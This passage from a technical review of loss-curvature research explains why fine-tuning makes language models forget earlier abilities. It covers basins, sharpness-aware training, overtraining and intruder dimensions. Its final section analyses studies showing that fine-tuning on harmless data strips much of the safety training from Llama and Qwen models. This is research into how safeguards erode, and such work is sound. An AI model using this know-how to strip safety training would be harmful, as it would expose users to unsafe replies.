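Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared steps of equal length in different directions more systematically. In 2024, Peng and colleagues had described a "safety basin", a region around a model's weights within which the model stays safe. Chen and colleagues extended this idea to general knowledge, mathematics and coding. They tested three open, instruction-trained models with seven or eight billion weights each.

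Moving the weights in random directions barely changed scores at first, then made them collapse. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score, initially 0.88, stayed at 0.86 or above with noise of up to 0.002 per weight, then fell to 0.74 at 0.004 and zero at 0.006. Noise of just 0.001 on each of seven billion weights gives an update of length 84, so these basins are wide compared with the GRPO update that Hoy and colleagues measured.

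Chen and colleagues used gradients to search for the direction in which an update of a given length raised the loss most. All abilities collapsed even at the shortest length they tried.

Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and rescaled each update to the length of the random noise:

- The official long-context version, which they take to have been trained on data similar to the original, behaved much like a random direction.
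- One pass over Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, gave a narrower basin with steeper sides.
- Ten steps on harmful requests with compliant answers made safety collapse quickly, while the other scores stayed intact.

The last result shows that the same direction can be steep for one ability and flat for another, so no single curvature describes how fragile a model is.

Basins also grew with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with half a billion weights, had almost no basin, and its scores declined smoothly as noise increased. The 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as large as the 7-billion-weight model's. This fits the random-step argument if larger models add mostly flat directions, but Chen and colleagues did not measure curvature to check whether they do.

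A few random directions might not represent billions of dimensions, so Chen and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson method, which turns the number of successes in a random sample into a lower limit on the true share. If 44 random directions out of 44 leave a score unchanged, we can be 99% confident that more than 90% of all directions do, because a share of 90% or less would produce that result less than 1% of the time. They report this level of confidence for Qwen2.5-7B's safety score with noise of 0.01 per weight. That noise level is hard to reconcile with their own figures for the same model, in which the safety score stays constant only up to 0.001. More importantly, the test covers random directions, while fine-tuning follows a direction computed from gradients, which may well be one of the exceptions.

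The flat floor of a basin comes partly from right-or-wrong scoring. If the probability of a correct token falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a model that always picks the most likely token still answers correctly, so its score doesn't change. When Chen and colleagues measured likelihood instead, performance changed smoothly, with no flat floor, which is consistent with the quadratic rule. They argue that the basins reflect more than this threshold effect, because the wording of answers often changed inside a basin while the final answer stayed right. But this also means that an unchanged benchmark score doesn't show that the outputs are unchanged.

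Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any fine-tuning can lower a model's average score when random noise of size σ is added to its weights. If the score lies between 0 and 1, an update of length L can lower this average by at most L/(√(2π)σ). For their example basin of 0.003, the limit is 133 per unit of length, which allows an update of length 0.0075 to take the average from 1 to 0. Their tighter version still permits near-total loss at a length of about 0.01. In experiments by Hoy and colleagues, GRPO's update after a single task had a length of 1.00. Chen and colleagues call their guarantee loose, and for realistic fine-tunes it is too loose to use. Because it depends on length alone, it has to cover the worst direction, which is far steeper than the typical one.

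### Training that widens the basin

The size of a basin can depend on how the model was pretrained. Chen and colleagues pretrained a small GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. At every step, they added random noise to the weights, calculated the gradient at the noisy position and applied it to the original weights. This trains the model to perform well across a neighbourhood of weights. The model learned more slowly at first than one trained in the usual way, but largely caught up. It also resisted noise better and lost less performance when fine-tuned on Alpaca.

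They conclude that damage from noise sets an upper limit on damage from ordinary fine-tuning, since fine-tuning is at least meant to improve the model. Their own Alpaca test on Qwen2.5-7B is evidence against this for steps of equal length, because the fine-tuning direction was steeper than the random ones. The small-model experiment supports the weaker claim that models more resistant to noise also tend to forget less.

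Watts and colleagues reached a similar result with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, this method moves the weights a short way in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training away from narrow valleys in the loss. When a standard model with 60 million weights, pretrained on 192 billion tokens, was fine-tuned on code, its pretraining loss rose by about 0.5. The rise was about 0.1 for a SAM model fine-tuned to the same loss on code. SAM had lowered the curvature along the fine-tuning direction, on which the quadratic rule depends.

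When Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss, the SAM models still forgot less, which suggests that SAM does more than slow pretraining the way stopping early would. Two changes that take less compute than SAM also reduced forgetting: a higher peak learning rate and a shorter final phase in which the rate falls. Both helped even at settings that made the pretrained model itself slightly worse.

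They then tried SAM on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights that had already been trained on four trillion tokens. They trained it on 50 billion more, with either SAM or the standard method. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version averaged 42.9 on general benchmarks and the standard version 43.2. After fine-tuning on math problems from the MetaMath dataset, the SAM version had lost 31% less than the standard version. It lost 35% less after fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, but SAM brought no improvement on a music dataset. A developer who chose between the two versions by their benchmark scores before fine-tuning would have picked the standard one, even though it was more fragile.

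### Overtraining

The work on SAM followed an earlier finding that longer pretraining can make a model more fragile. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same data. The pretrained model kept improving as it saw more text. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations, the version that had seen 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion, scoring up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. This put it roughly level with a version that had seen only 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

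The saved versions came from a single training run, so they also differed in their learning rate when they were saved. To remove that difference, the researchers pretrained their own models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero each time. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more text a model had been trained on, the more the noise raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The same happened when they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate.

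Overtraining begins when this growing sensitivity outweighs the gains from further pretraining. That point came earlier with larger noise or a higher fine-tuning learning rate. Choosing the best learning rate for each model removed the effect on some datasets but not on others, because a rate low enough to protect the old abilities can be too low to learn the new task.

Their theory shows how noise can do more damage to a network that has learned more. A two-layer linear network learns the singular directions of its task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a direction of strength s removes an error of s². But random noise in the weights then disturbs that direction too, which adds 2dγ²s to the expected loss, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, the added loss is 2s. A direction of strength 3 removes an error of 9 and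 adds an expected loss of 6, so it is worth learning. A direction of strength 1 removes 1 and adds 2, so a network that will later receive this noise would do better without it.

It is uncertain how far the finding extends to larger models. Springer, Goyal and colleagues did not see overtraining in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That model was trained on far fewer tokens per weight than the smaller one, so the effect might appear with more training. Larger models might also resist it because of their wider basins.

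Later work gives mixed support. Watts and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original study, found that curvature along the fine-tuning direction rose steadily with the length of pretraining. Chen and colleagues found the opposite: the basin of their small GPT-2 model widened during pretraining, and they suggest that overtraining might be beneficial. The two results may concern different stages of pretraining. The GPT-2 model was trained on about 160 tokens per weight, eight times the commonly recommended 20. OLMo-1B had been trained on about 2,300 tokens per weight when Springer, Goyal and colleagues found the best results. A basin could widen while a model acquires its basic abilities and narrow much later, but nobody appears to have followed one model through both stages with the same measure.

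### Newly learned behaviour is fragile too

Fine-tuning also changes curvature for the task it teaches. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on small Sudoku puzzles with evolution strategies. At several points in training, they made 300 noisy copies of the model at each of several noise levels. At the start, noise hardly changed the average score, although some copies did better and others worse. After 100 training steps, noise consistently lowered the average, and after 500 it lowered the average further. The model may have moved into a steeper region. Noise may also have had little effect on the average at the start because the model had little skill at Sudoku to lose.

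For most of the run, every noisy copy scored worse than the model it came from, yet training continued to improve the model. The random-step argument helps explain this. In billions of dimensions, all random steps of a given noise level have almost the same length and meet almost the same average curvature, so curvature lowers every copy's score by a similar amount. The differences between their scores therefore come mostly from the gradient. The update is also much shorter than the noise that produced it. With the settings Dailey and colleagues used, averaging 30 copies and applying a smaller step size cuts the length from about 84 to about 8. Under the quadratic rule, this reduces the harm from curvature by a factor of about 120.

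*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* examines how further training erases a fine-tuned behaviour. Pythia-70M, a small language model, was fine-tuned on data mixed with varying proportions of pretraining data, then trained on pretraining data alone. The paper splits each step's effect on the fine-tuning loss into a first-order part, from the overlap of gradients, and a second-order part, from curvature. When the fine-tuning mix had contained less pretraining data, the curvature part mattered more and the loss was steeper in the direction the model moved back. The behaviour could therefore disappear even when the gradients of the pretraining and fine-tuning data did not conflict. This supports mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning, although results from such a small model may not carry over to large ones.

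Only a few directions seem to matter for learning a new task. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites Liang and colleagues, who found that a small number of high-curvature directions account for most of the improvement during fine-tuning. It also cites a study in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to only 13 parameters. From these findings, *Neural Thickets* describes a broad basin with a few task-relevant directions running through it. If this is right, most of the movement in a long update is unnecessary for the new task. But a short update can still do harm if an old ability degrades quickly along the few directions the new task needs.

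### Flattening a model without changing it

Curvature depends partly on how a network stores a function. Take a model that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. It gives the same outputs with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. For an input of 1, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is (b, a). If we measure a change in the output by half its square, the greatest curvature is a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair of weights and 100.01 for the second.

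| Weights | Greatest curvature | Cost of a step of 0.1 in the steepest direction |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 2 | 0.01 |
| a = 10, b = 0.1 | 100.01 | 0.50 |

A given change in the output does the same harm in both versions, but a weight step of a given length can change the output far more in the unbalanced one.

*SIB* turns this into a method called scale invariant balancing, which rescales a language model's weights before fine-tuning so that the outputs stay the same but the loss becomes flatter. The idea comes from quantisation, which rounds weights to fewer digits to save memory and also works better in flat models. In some experiments, ordinary fine-tuning showed a gradual trade-off between learning and forgetting, and balancing improved it. Balancing made little difference in the others, where ordinary fine-tuning caused no forgetting.

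*Learning-Forgetting Optimality in Supervised Finetuning*, a companion paper on the same method, reports that forgetting can begin abruptly instead of trading off gradually against learning. In some cases, a model learned the new task without forgetting until the training settings crossed a threshold. Beyond it, the model forgot catastrophically and learned no more than before. Established methods for preventing forgetting made little difference there, so a developer would gain more from finding settings short of the threshold than from using those methods beyond it.

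## How do updates disturb the main directions of a weight matrix?

Calculating the full curvature of a large language model takes an impractical amount of computing. A matrix's singular directions are a rough substitute that we can compute from the weights alone. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that in the first attention layer of three open models, a block of the strongest directions that made up 5% of the matrix held about 20% of the squared gradients used to compute the Fisher information. Changes to the strongest directions therefore tend to affect the outputs more than average, although most of the sensitivity lies outside this block.

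### Rotation, strength and order

For the earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), an update can change the strengths of 3 and 1, rotate the singular directions away from the two axes, or change which direction is stronger.

| Rows of the update | Strengths afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) and (0, 0) | 3.5 and 1 | The strongest direction gets stronger |
| (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) | 3.12 and 0.88 | Both directions rotate by 13° |
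| (0, 0) and (0, 4) | 5 and 3 | The weaker direction overtakes the stronger one |

An update rotates the directions further when their strengths are closer together. If the strengths had been 3 and 2.9, the update that rotated the directions by 13° would have rotated them by 42°. The two directions would still span the same plane, however, so individual directions can rotate a long way without changing the space they span together.

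In a large matrix, the direction that overtakes the others may resemble none of the original ones. Suppose this new direction is an equal mixture of 16 old ones. Its cosine with each of them is 0.25, because the squared cosines must add up to 1 and 16 × 0.25² = 1. Researchers usually call a strong new direction an intruder dimension if its cosine with every original direction is below 0.5, so this one is an intruder. It contains nothing that the old directions did not already cover, but the matrix now amplifies this particular mixture as a unit. A matrix with only two original directions cannot have an intruder, because any new direction has a cosine of at least 0.71 with one of them.

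An intruder with strength σ, input direction v and output direction u adds σ(v · x)u to the layer's output for every input x. If inputs from old tasks have a component along v, the intruder changes their outputs too.

### Finding intruders and scaling them

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) first described intruder dimensions in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. For every weight matrix, they compared each of the ten strongest output directions after fine-tuning with all the original ones, and counted it as an intruder if its highest cosine similarity to any of them fell below a cutoff. They did this for RoBERTa-base, which they fine-tuned on six text classification tasks, and for versions of LLaMA2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on mathematics or code.

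LoRA produced intruders in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to 256 but none at rank 2,048. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, almost never produced them. Intruders started weak and grew stronger as training continued. On code, though, the two methods produced similar numbers of intruders when Shuttleworth and colleagues looked beyond the ten strongest directions. They suggest that the large shift from ordinary language to code explains this.

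Models with more intruders tended to forget more, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for RoBERTa models trained at different learning rates and 0.59 for LLaMA2-7B. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task. A higher learning rate also makes the whole update larger, so the correlations with forgetting alone cannot show that intruders cause it.

Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore changed the strength of the top intruder in each matrix after training:

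W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ = 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder. Forgetting is measured as the rise in loss on text like that used in pretraining. The table shows the effect of cutting the intruders to 30% of their strength.

| Model and new task | LoRA rank | Change in new-task accuracy (%) | Change in forgetting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
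| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 16 | −1.6 | −37.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 64 | −5.0 | −12.7 |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | −1.6 | −50.6 |
| RoBERTa, logical entailment | 1 | −8.3 | −14.5 |

Smaller reductions in the intruders' strength often don't lower accuracy. Halving their strength in the rank-256 mathematics model reduced forgetting by 25% and raised accuracy by 1.8%. Strengthening RoBERTa's intruders by half increased forgetting but barely changed accuracy. As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened an original direction of similar strength next to each intruder, and forgetting increased.

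These experiments are good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting. The paper's abstract attributes the great majority of it to them, but the paper's own figures do not support that. Weakening the intruders reduced forgetting by at most 52% in any experiment. In the rank-1 entailment model, where a matrix can hardly have more than one intruder, at least 85% of the forgetting remained. An intruder also consists mostly of new material, so weakening it partly undoes the fine-tuning, and the control does not show whether weakening some other part of the update by the same amount would have helped as well. Forgetting can also occur without intruders, since full fine-tuning produced none in these experiments and usually caused more forgetting than LoRA.

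### The strength at which an intruder appears

Shuttleworth and colleagues pointed out that adding a random direction stronger than any in the original matrix should create an intruder. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate the required strength more precisely. They multiply a finished LoRA update by a factor s, so that the matrix becomes W + sγBA, and predict that an intruder first appears at

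s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

Here σ₁(BA) is the strength of the strongest direction in BA. LoRA multiplies BA by a fixed number γ, usually the setting α divided by the rank, so the update the model uses has strength γσ₁(BA). The critical strength θ̄ depends only on the original matrix. If θ̄ is 6, γ is 2 and σ₁(BA) is 1.5, then s* = 6/3 = 2, and the update would have to double before an intruder appeared. If σ₁(BA) were 4, s* would be 0.75, and the model would already have an intruder at s = 1, the strength at which it was trained.

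For a square matrix with p singular directions of strengths σ₁ to σₚ, the critical strength follows from

1/θ̄ = (1/p) Σ z₀ / (z₀² − σᵢ²)

where z₀ lies just above the largest strength, σ₁. (Other shapes need an extra term.) To derive this, Xie and Alanwar start with an update that has a single direction of strength θ. An exact equation gives the strengths of the combined matrix from the overlaps between the update and each original direction. If the update points in a random direction, all the squared overlaps are about 1/p. The combined matrix then has a new top strength z when 1/θ equals the average on the right, with z in place of z₀. That average falls as z rises, so a weak update, whose 1/θ is large, has no solution above the old maximum.

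For example, in a large square matrix of random numbers whose strongest direction has strength 2, θ̄ is 1. An update of strength 1.5 produces a new top direction of strength 2.17, even though the update is weaker than the old maximum. Shuttleworth and colleagues' condition would have required a strength above 2.

A weakness of the formula is that someone has to choose how far above σ₁ to place z₀, because one term of the sum grows without limit as z₀ approaches σ₁. Xie and Alanwar tried distances from 0.01% to 3%. For a typical matrix, the highest resulting threshold was 2.2 to 2.4 times the lowest in the five models that predict text token by token in the usual way, and 3.4 to 4.3 times the lowest in two models with other designs.

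The threshold helps explain why full fine-tuning creates almost no intruders. Full fine-tuning spread its update over roughly 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest part of the update outside the leading original directions typically reached only 0.005 of the critical strength in Qwen and 0.008 in Llama. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to spreading, but spreading can account for only part of it. An update spread evenly over 385 directions has a top strength about 20 times lower than an equally long update in one direction, while the measured strengths were 125 to 200 times below the critical strength. The updates must also have been shorter or lain more within the leading original directions.

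### Predictions for 18 adapters

Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters (trained LoRA updates) for seven models. For each of 9,840 weight matrices, they scaled the update through 25 strengths and recorded the first strength at which an intruder appeared. They decided before scanning that the formula would pass if at least 70% of its predictions fell within a factor of two and its ranking of the matrices correlated with the measured ranking at 0.6 or more.

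The formula passed both tests. On average across adapters, 82% of predictions were within a factor of two, and the rank correlation was 0.66. Given one matrix with intruders at s = 1 and one without, the formula ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. It did about as well on six adapters that other people had trained, and on Mamba, a language model without attention layers.

Simpler rules came close, however. Giving every matrix in an adapter that adapter's median measured threshold put 83% of predictions within a factor of two. This constant can't replace the formula, because finding it requires running the scans, and it can't be used to predict which matrices will develop intruders first. But its success shows that thresholds within one adapter are close together, so the formula's 82% is only weak evidence for it. Replacing θ̄ with the strength of the strongest original direction,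 as Shuttleworth and colleagues had suggested, put fewer predictions within a factor of two (71%) but ranked the matrices slightly better, with a correlation of 0.72.

Intruders also consistently appeared at lower strengths than predicted, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. This was partly because trained updates do not point in random directions and partly because an adapter with many directions has many chances to cross the threshold. Two ways of placing z₀ erred on opposite sides, and averaging the two put 98% of predictions within a factor of two of the actual strength. Xie and Alanwar chose this average after seeing their own results, but it then reached 99.7% on the six outside adapters.

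### Forgetting beyond the threshold

Xie and Alanwar tested whether forgetting begins at the same point by scaling whole adapters and measuring perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Adapter | Median measured threshold | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, mathematics, rank 256 | 0.65 | – | 9.7 | 9,092 | – |
| Llama, mathematics, rank 256 | 1.74 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |
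| Qwen, instructions, rank 16 | 3.80 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

At s = 1, 91% of the matrices in the Mistral model had intruders. Across 16 adapters, the strength at which perplexity reached 1.5 times its original value was typically 1.4 times the median threshold, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.86. The overall size of the updates could explain this correlation, as it could the earlier ones, because an adapter with a large update has a low threshold and would also do more damage when scaled up.

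Xie and Alanwar then varied which matrices they updated while keeping the total length of the update the same. In one version, they scaled up only the matrices that the formula placed above their thresholds, and in the other only those it placed below. Mistral's perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 in the first version and to 39 in the second. But 221 of Mistral's 224 such matrices were above the threshold, so the experiment compared a change to nearly the whole model with a very large change to three matrices. That is weak evidence about the thresholds. Qwen's result is more informative because its split was more even, with 143 matrices above and 53 below. Its perplexity rose by 4.20 in the first version and 2.69 in the second.

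They also built artificial updates of equal length for about 24 of Qwen's matrices. Updates along a single random direction created an intruder in every matrix, at almost exactly the predicted strength. Updates spread over 16 random directions created intruders only at three times that strength, and updates along the strongest original directions never created any. This is strong evidence about what creates intruders, though the experiment did not measure forgetting.

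The threshold also gives a rule for limiting LoRA. For each matrix, the rule lowers α, and never raises it, so that the update should end training at a chosen fraction of the threshold. Estimating the update's final strength requires one figure from an earlier training run. With a limit of 70% of the threshold, fine-tuning raised Mistral's perplexity by 1.77 instead of 4.71, a 62% cut in forgetting, and the model predicted the new task's text slightly better. A limit of 130% made forgetting worse. In Qwen, which had few intruders to begin with, the rule changed almost nothing.

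Simpler changes worked about as well for Mistral. Lowering α by the same average amount in every matrix gave similar results, though the separate limits were 16% better in perplexity and not clearly better in accuracy. Halving the learning rate did better than either, with a perplexity rise of only 1.12 and mathematics accuracy at least as high. The benefit therefore came mainly from a weaker update overall, not from setting a separate limit for each matrix. The formula is useful because it can indicate how fragile a model is before anyone tries several settings. It indicated that Mistral needed a weaker update and Qwen did not.

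### Rotation of the original directions

Full fine-tuning can cause forgetting without intruders, so some researchers have studied rotation instead. They usually measure it with principal angles, which compare whole groups of directions. The smallest principal angle is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each group. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. If all the angles are zero, the two groups span the same space, even if the individual directions within it have changed.

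Comparing directions one by one can be misleading. *ISO* (2026) paired each direction before training with the direction of the same rank afterwards, and found that many pairs were nearly perpendicular after supervised fine-tuning. But these directions may only have swapped ranks with their neighbours. A classical theorem guarantees that a group of leading directions rotates only slightly if the update is weaker than half the gap in strength between that group and the next direction. None of the 9,840 matrices that Xie and Alanwar scanned met this condition, so the theorem does not rule out large rotations in them.

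In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) linked rotation to lost ability. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B on a card game in which the model must combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-domain test. Accuracy under the changed rule peaked early and then declined, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising.

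Jin and colleagues then mixed parts of an early and a late version of each model. Restoring the early strengths in the late version made almost no difference. In LLaMA, restoring either the 768 strongest early directions or the 1,024 weakest recovered out-of-domain ability. They conclude that rotation of the directions matters more than changes in their strength.

The comparison is less balanced than it looks. The strengths had changed by at most about 0.005, so restoring them changed almost nothing in the matrices, whereas restoring all the directions would nearly recreate the early model. Only the partial restorations show where in the matrix the loss arose. Several other results from the same paper count against rotation as a general explanation:

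- Qwen's out-of-domain accuracy fell from about 20% to 14% during supervised fine-tuning, but restoring its early directions barely affected it.
- In one attention matrix, the total rotation after supervised fine-tuning was almost the same as after the reinforcement learning that followed, although reinforcement learning recovered part of the lost ability.
- In another measurement, the leading 384 input directions had rotated by less than 1° from the original model. The angle reached 14° only when the group included 512 directions.

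Jin and colleagues say their experiments do not amount to a complete causal theory. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning rotated leading directions more than reinforcement learning did, so the second result may not hold for other models.

A newer study suggests that the leading directions matter even when they hardly rotate. In *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026) trained three networks (a small robot-arm controller, an image classifier and GPT-2) on four tasks each, one after another. They treated directions with strengths outside the range expected in a random matrix as a sign of learning. In the example layers, the space spanned by the strongest directions mostly survived each new task. Its overlap with the old space was 0.77 to 0.89, where 1 means fully preserved and chance would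 give at most 0.20. The networks still forgot earlier tasks, and by the end the image classifier had lost 54% of what it had gained on the first three.

An update can change what a matrix does within its leading space without rotating that space. If a matrix scales the three axes by 3, 2 and 0.1, its two leading directions span the plane of the first two axes. An update that adds the first input coordinate to the second output coordinate leaves that plane unchanged, but the input (1, 0, 0) now gives (3, 1, 0) instead of (3, 0, 0).

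Kallel and colleagues tested this account by undoing parts of the weight change after training. Removing the part of a later task's update that involved the directions outside the random range improved performance on earlier tasks in 16 of 18 comparisons. Removing changes in an equal number of ordinary directions helped the earlier tasks far less and harmed the new task less, so old and new learning relied on the same directions. The researchers also fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 on four classification tasks while blocking changes in the directions outside the random range from the start. Its loss on ordinary web text rose by 0.24, compared with 0.31 without blocking. Blocking changes in ordinary directions instead made the rise slightly larger than it was without blocking.

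A new task's inputs help explain why it affects these directions. In the example layers, before training on the second task began, its inputs overlapped with the strongest directions 6.3 to 7.3 times as much as with ordinary ones. Because a matrix's gradient depends on its inputs, the updates also tended to fall along the strongest directions. In one layer of the image classifier, the parts of the matrix involving the strongest directions made up 11% of its entries but received 39% of the squared weight change.

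The weakest directions may also be unsafe to change. Protecting them too lowered GPT-2's loss on web text further, and *Least but not Last* (2026) recommends fine-tuning directions of intermediate strength.

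## Why do refusals break sooner than general knowledge?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo much of a model's safety training in a few dozen gradient steps. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two open models that already refused most harmful requests, on examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset. With their settings, training on 100 examples takes about 25 steps. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies to harmful requests and the score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test.

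| Model and method | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, 100 examples | Unsafe, 5,000 examples | MMLU, before | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

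Llama's refusals broke sooner than its general knowledge, but not more completely. The gap is also smaller than the raw MMLU scores suggest, because guessing on the test's four-option questions scores about 25. Training all the weights on 100 examples removed 31% of Llama's score above that level and 74% of its safe replies. With 5,000 examples, its MMLU score fell almost to the guessing level, while unsafe replies were slightly rarer than after 100. LoRA with 5,000 examples shows more clearly that refusals can fail while knowledge largely survives. Unsafe replies rose by 38.6 percentage points, while MMLU fell by only 3.3.

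Part of the difference may come from how refusals and knowledge are tested. A refusal usually depends on one choice at the start of the reply, and every harmful request calls for the same choice. If refusal is more likely than compliance by a similar margin on most of these requests, a modest general shift towards compliance flips many replies at once. Knowledge questions have different correct answers, so no single shift makes the model get them all wrong. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites a related explanation, that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, and another, that models slip back towards their pretraining behaviour because pretraining used so much more data.

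The amount of damage also depends on the settings. *DataRx* (2026) disputes an earlier conclusion that people who fine-tune on ordinary tasks are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. It suggests that the earlier work used low learning rates and models with stronger initial safety. Higher learning rates generally gave better accuracy on the new task, so developers have a reason to choose them.

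### How training could bend towards refusals

Springer and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, attribute the loss of refusals to the bending of the training path towards steep directions. Their theory requires three conditions:

- Nearly all the curvature for refusals lies in a few steep directions.
- The new task's first gradient has almost no component along those directions.
- The curvature of the new task's loss turns the path towards them as the weights move.

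Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at the starting weights, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time t (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), the weights have moved by about −tg. The gradient there is about g − tHg. Adding up the movement so far gives

Δθ ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

Even if g misses the steep directions, Hg may not.

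For example, suppose the new task has the loss −a + ab, where a and b are two weights that start at zero, and refusals depend only on b, with a curvature of 100. The first gradient is (−1, 0), so training first raises only a. Once a is above zero, lowering b also reduces the loss, and by time t, b has fallen by about t²/2. The last column shows the damage if b had moved at a steady rate from the start.

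| Training time | Change in a | Change in b | Damage to refusals | Damage with steady movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16 when the path has to bend, and by 4 when the overlap exists from the start. In general, the theory predicts damage of at least about γ²t⁴/8, where γ measures how strongly Hg points along the steep directions, weighted by their curvature. In the example, γ is 10. Springer and colleagues use this fourth-power law to explain why safety can seem to fail suddenly after changing little early in training.

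They call the damage "structurally inevitable", but it follows only under their conditions and early in training, while the formula for the path is still accurate. Even then, any small overlap in the first gradient contributes movement proportional to t, which outweighs the bending at the very beginning. The proof also subtracts an unspecified error term that grows with t³, which for small t can be larger than a term that grows with t⁴. The proof as written therefore does not establish the law for the period it is meant to describe.

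The steep directions can also rotate as the weights move. If refusals in the example depended on b + a²/2 instead of b, the curvature at the start would be the same and the path would bend in the same way. But b falls by about as much as a²/2 rises, so refusals would be almost undamaged. An appendix to the paper allows for this rotation, and the law then holds only if the coupling γ exceeds a constant that reflects how fast the steep directions rotate.

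### What the overlap scores measured

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They estimated the Fisher information matrix from the gradients of 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated. This is only weak evidence for their first condition, because a matrix estimated from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, whatever skill the answers show. They also did not compare safety with another skill.

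They then fine-tuned both models on several datasets and had Gemini-2.5-Flash rate the replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. These are the average ratings for the three harmless datasets:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
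| 100 general instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |

The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA results for Llama show no increase. The effect of a task also depended on the model. When the team trained all the weights, maths problems did the most damage in Qwen and the least in Llama.

To predict the damage, the researchers calculated an overlap score for each update. They reduced the finished update of every matrix to 4,096 numbers by random projection and computed ΔθᵀFΔθ, which is twice the damage that the quadratic rule predicts. When all weights were trained, the harmless datasets scored clearly lower than three of the four datasets that the researchers expected to do more harm. But the score matched the type of dataset better than it matched the actual damage. In Qwen, training on the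 maths problems produced a harmfulness rating of 3.42, not far below the 3.68 to 3.98 from the four datasets expected to do more harm.

With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that intruder dimensions may have shifted the model's main directions, or that bending matters more under LoRA. But the quadratic rule depends only on the final weights, so if it held for these updates, the score should have predicted harm regardless of the path training took. This suggests that the updates were too large for the rule or that the overlap estimate was too noisy.

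For the same reason, a high score cannot show whether an update overlapped with the steep directions from the start or bent towards them later. The team did not measure γ because they considered the calculation to require too much compute. Their experiments partly support the idea that overlap matters, but do not test whether updates bend towards the steep directions.

### A change near the output

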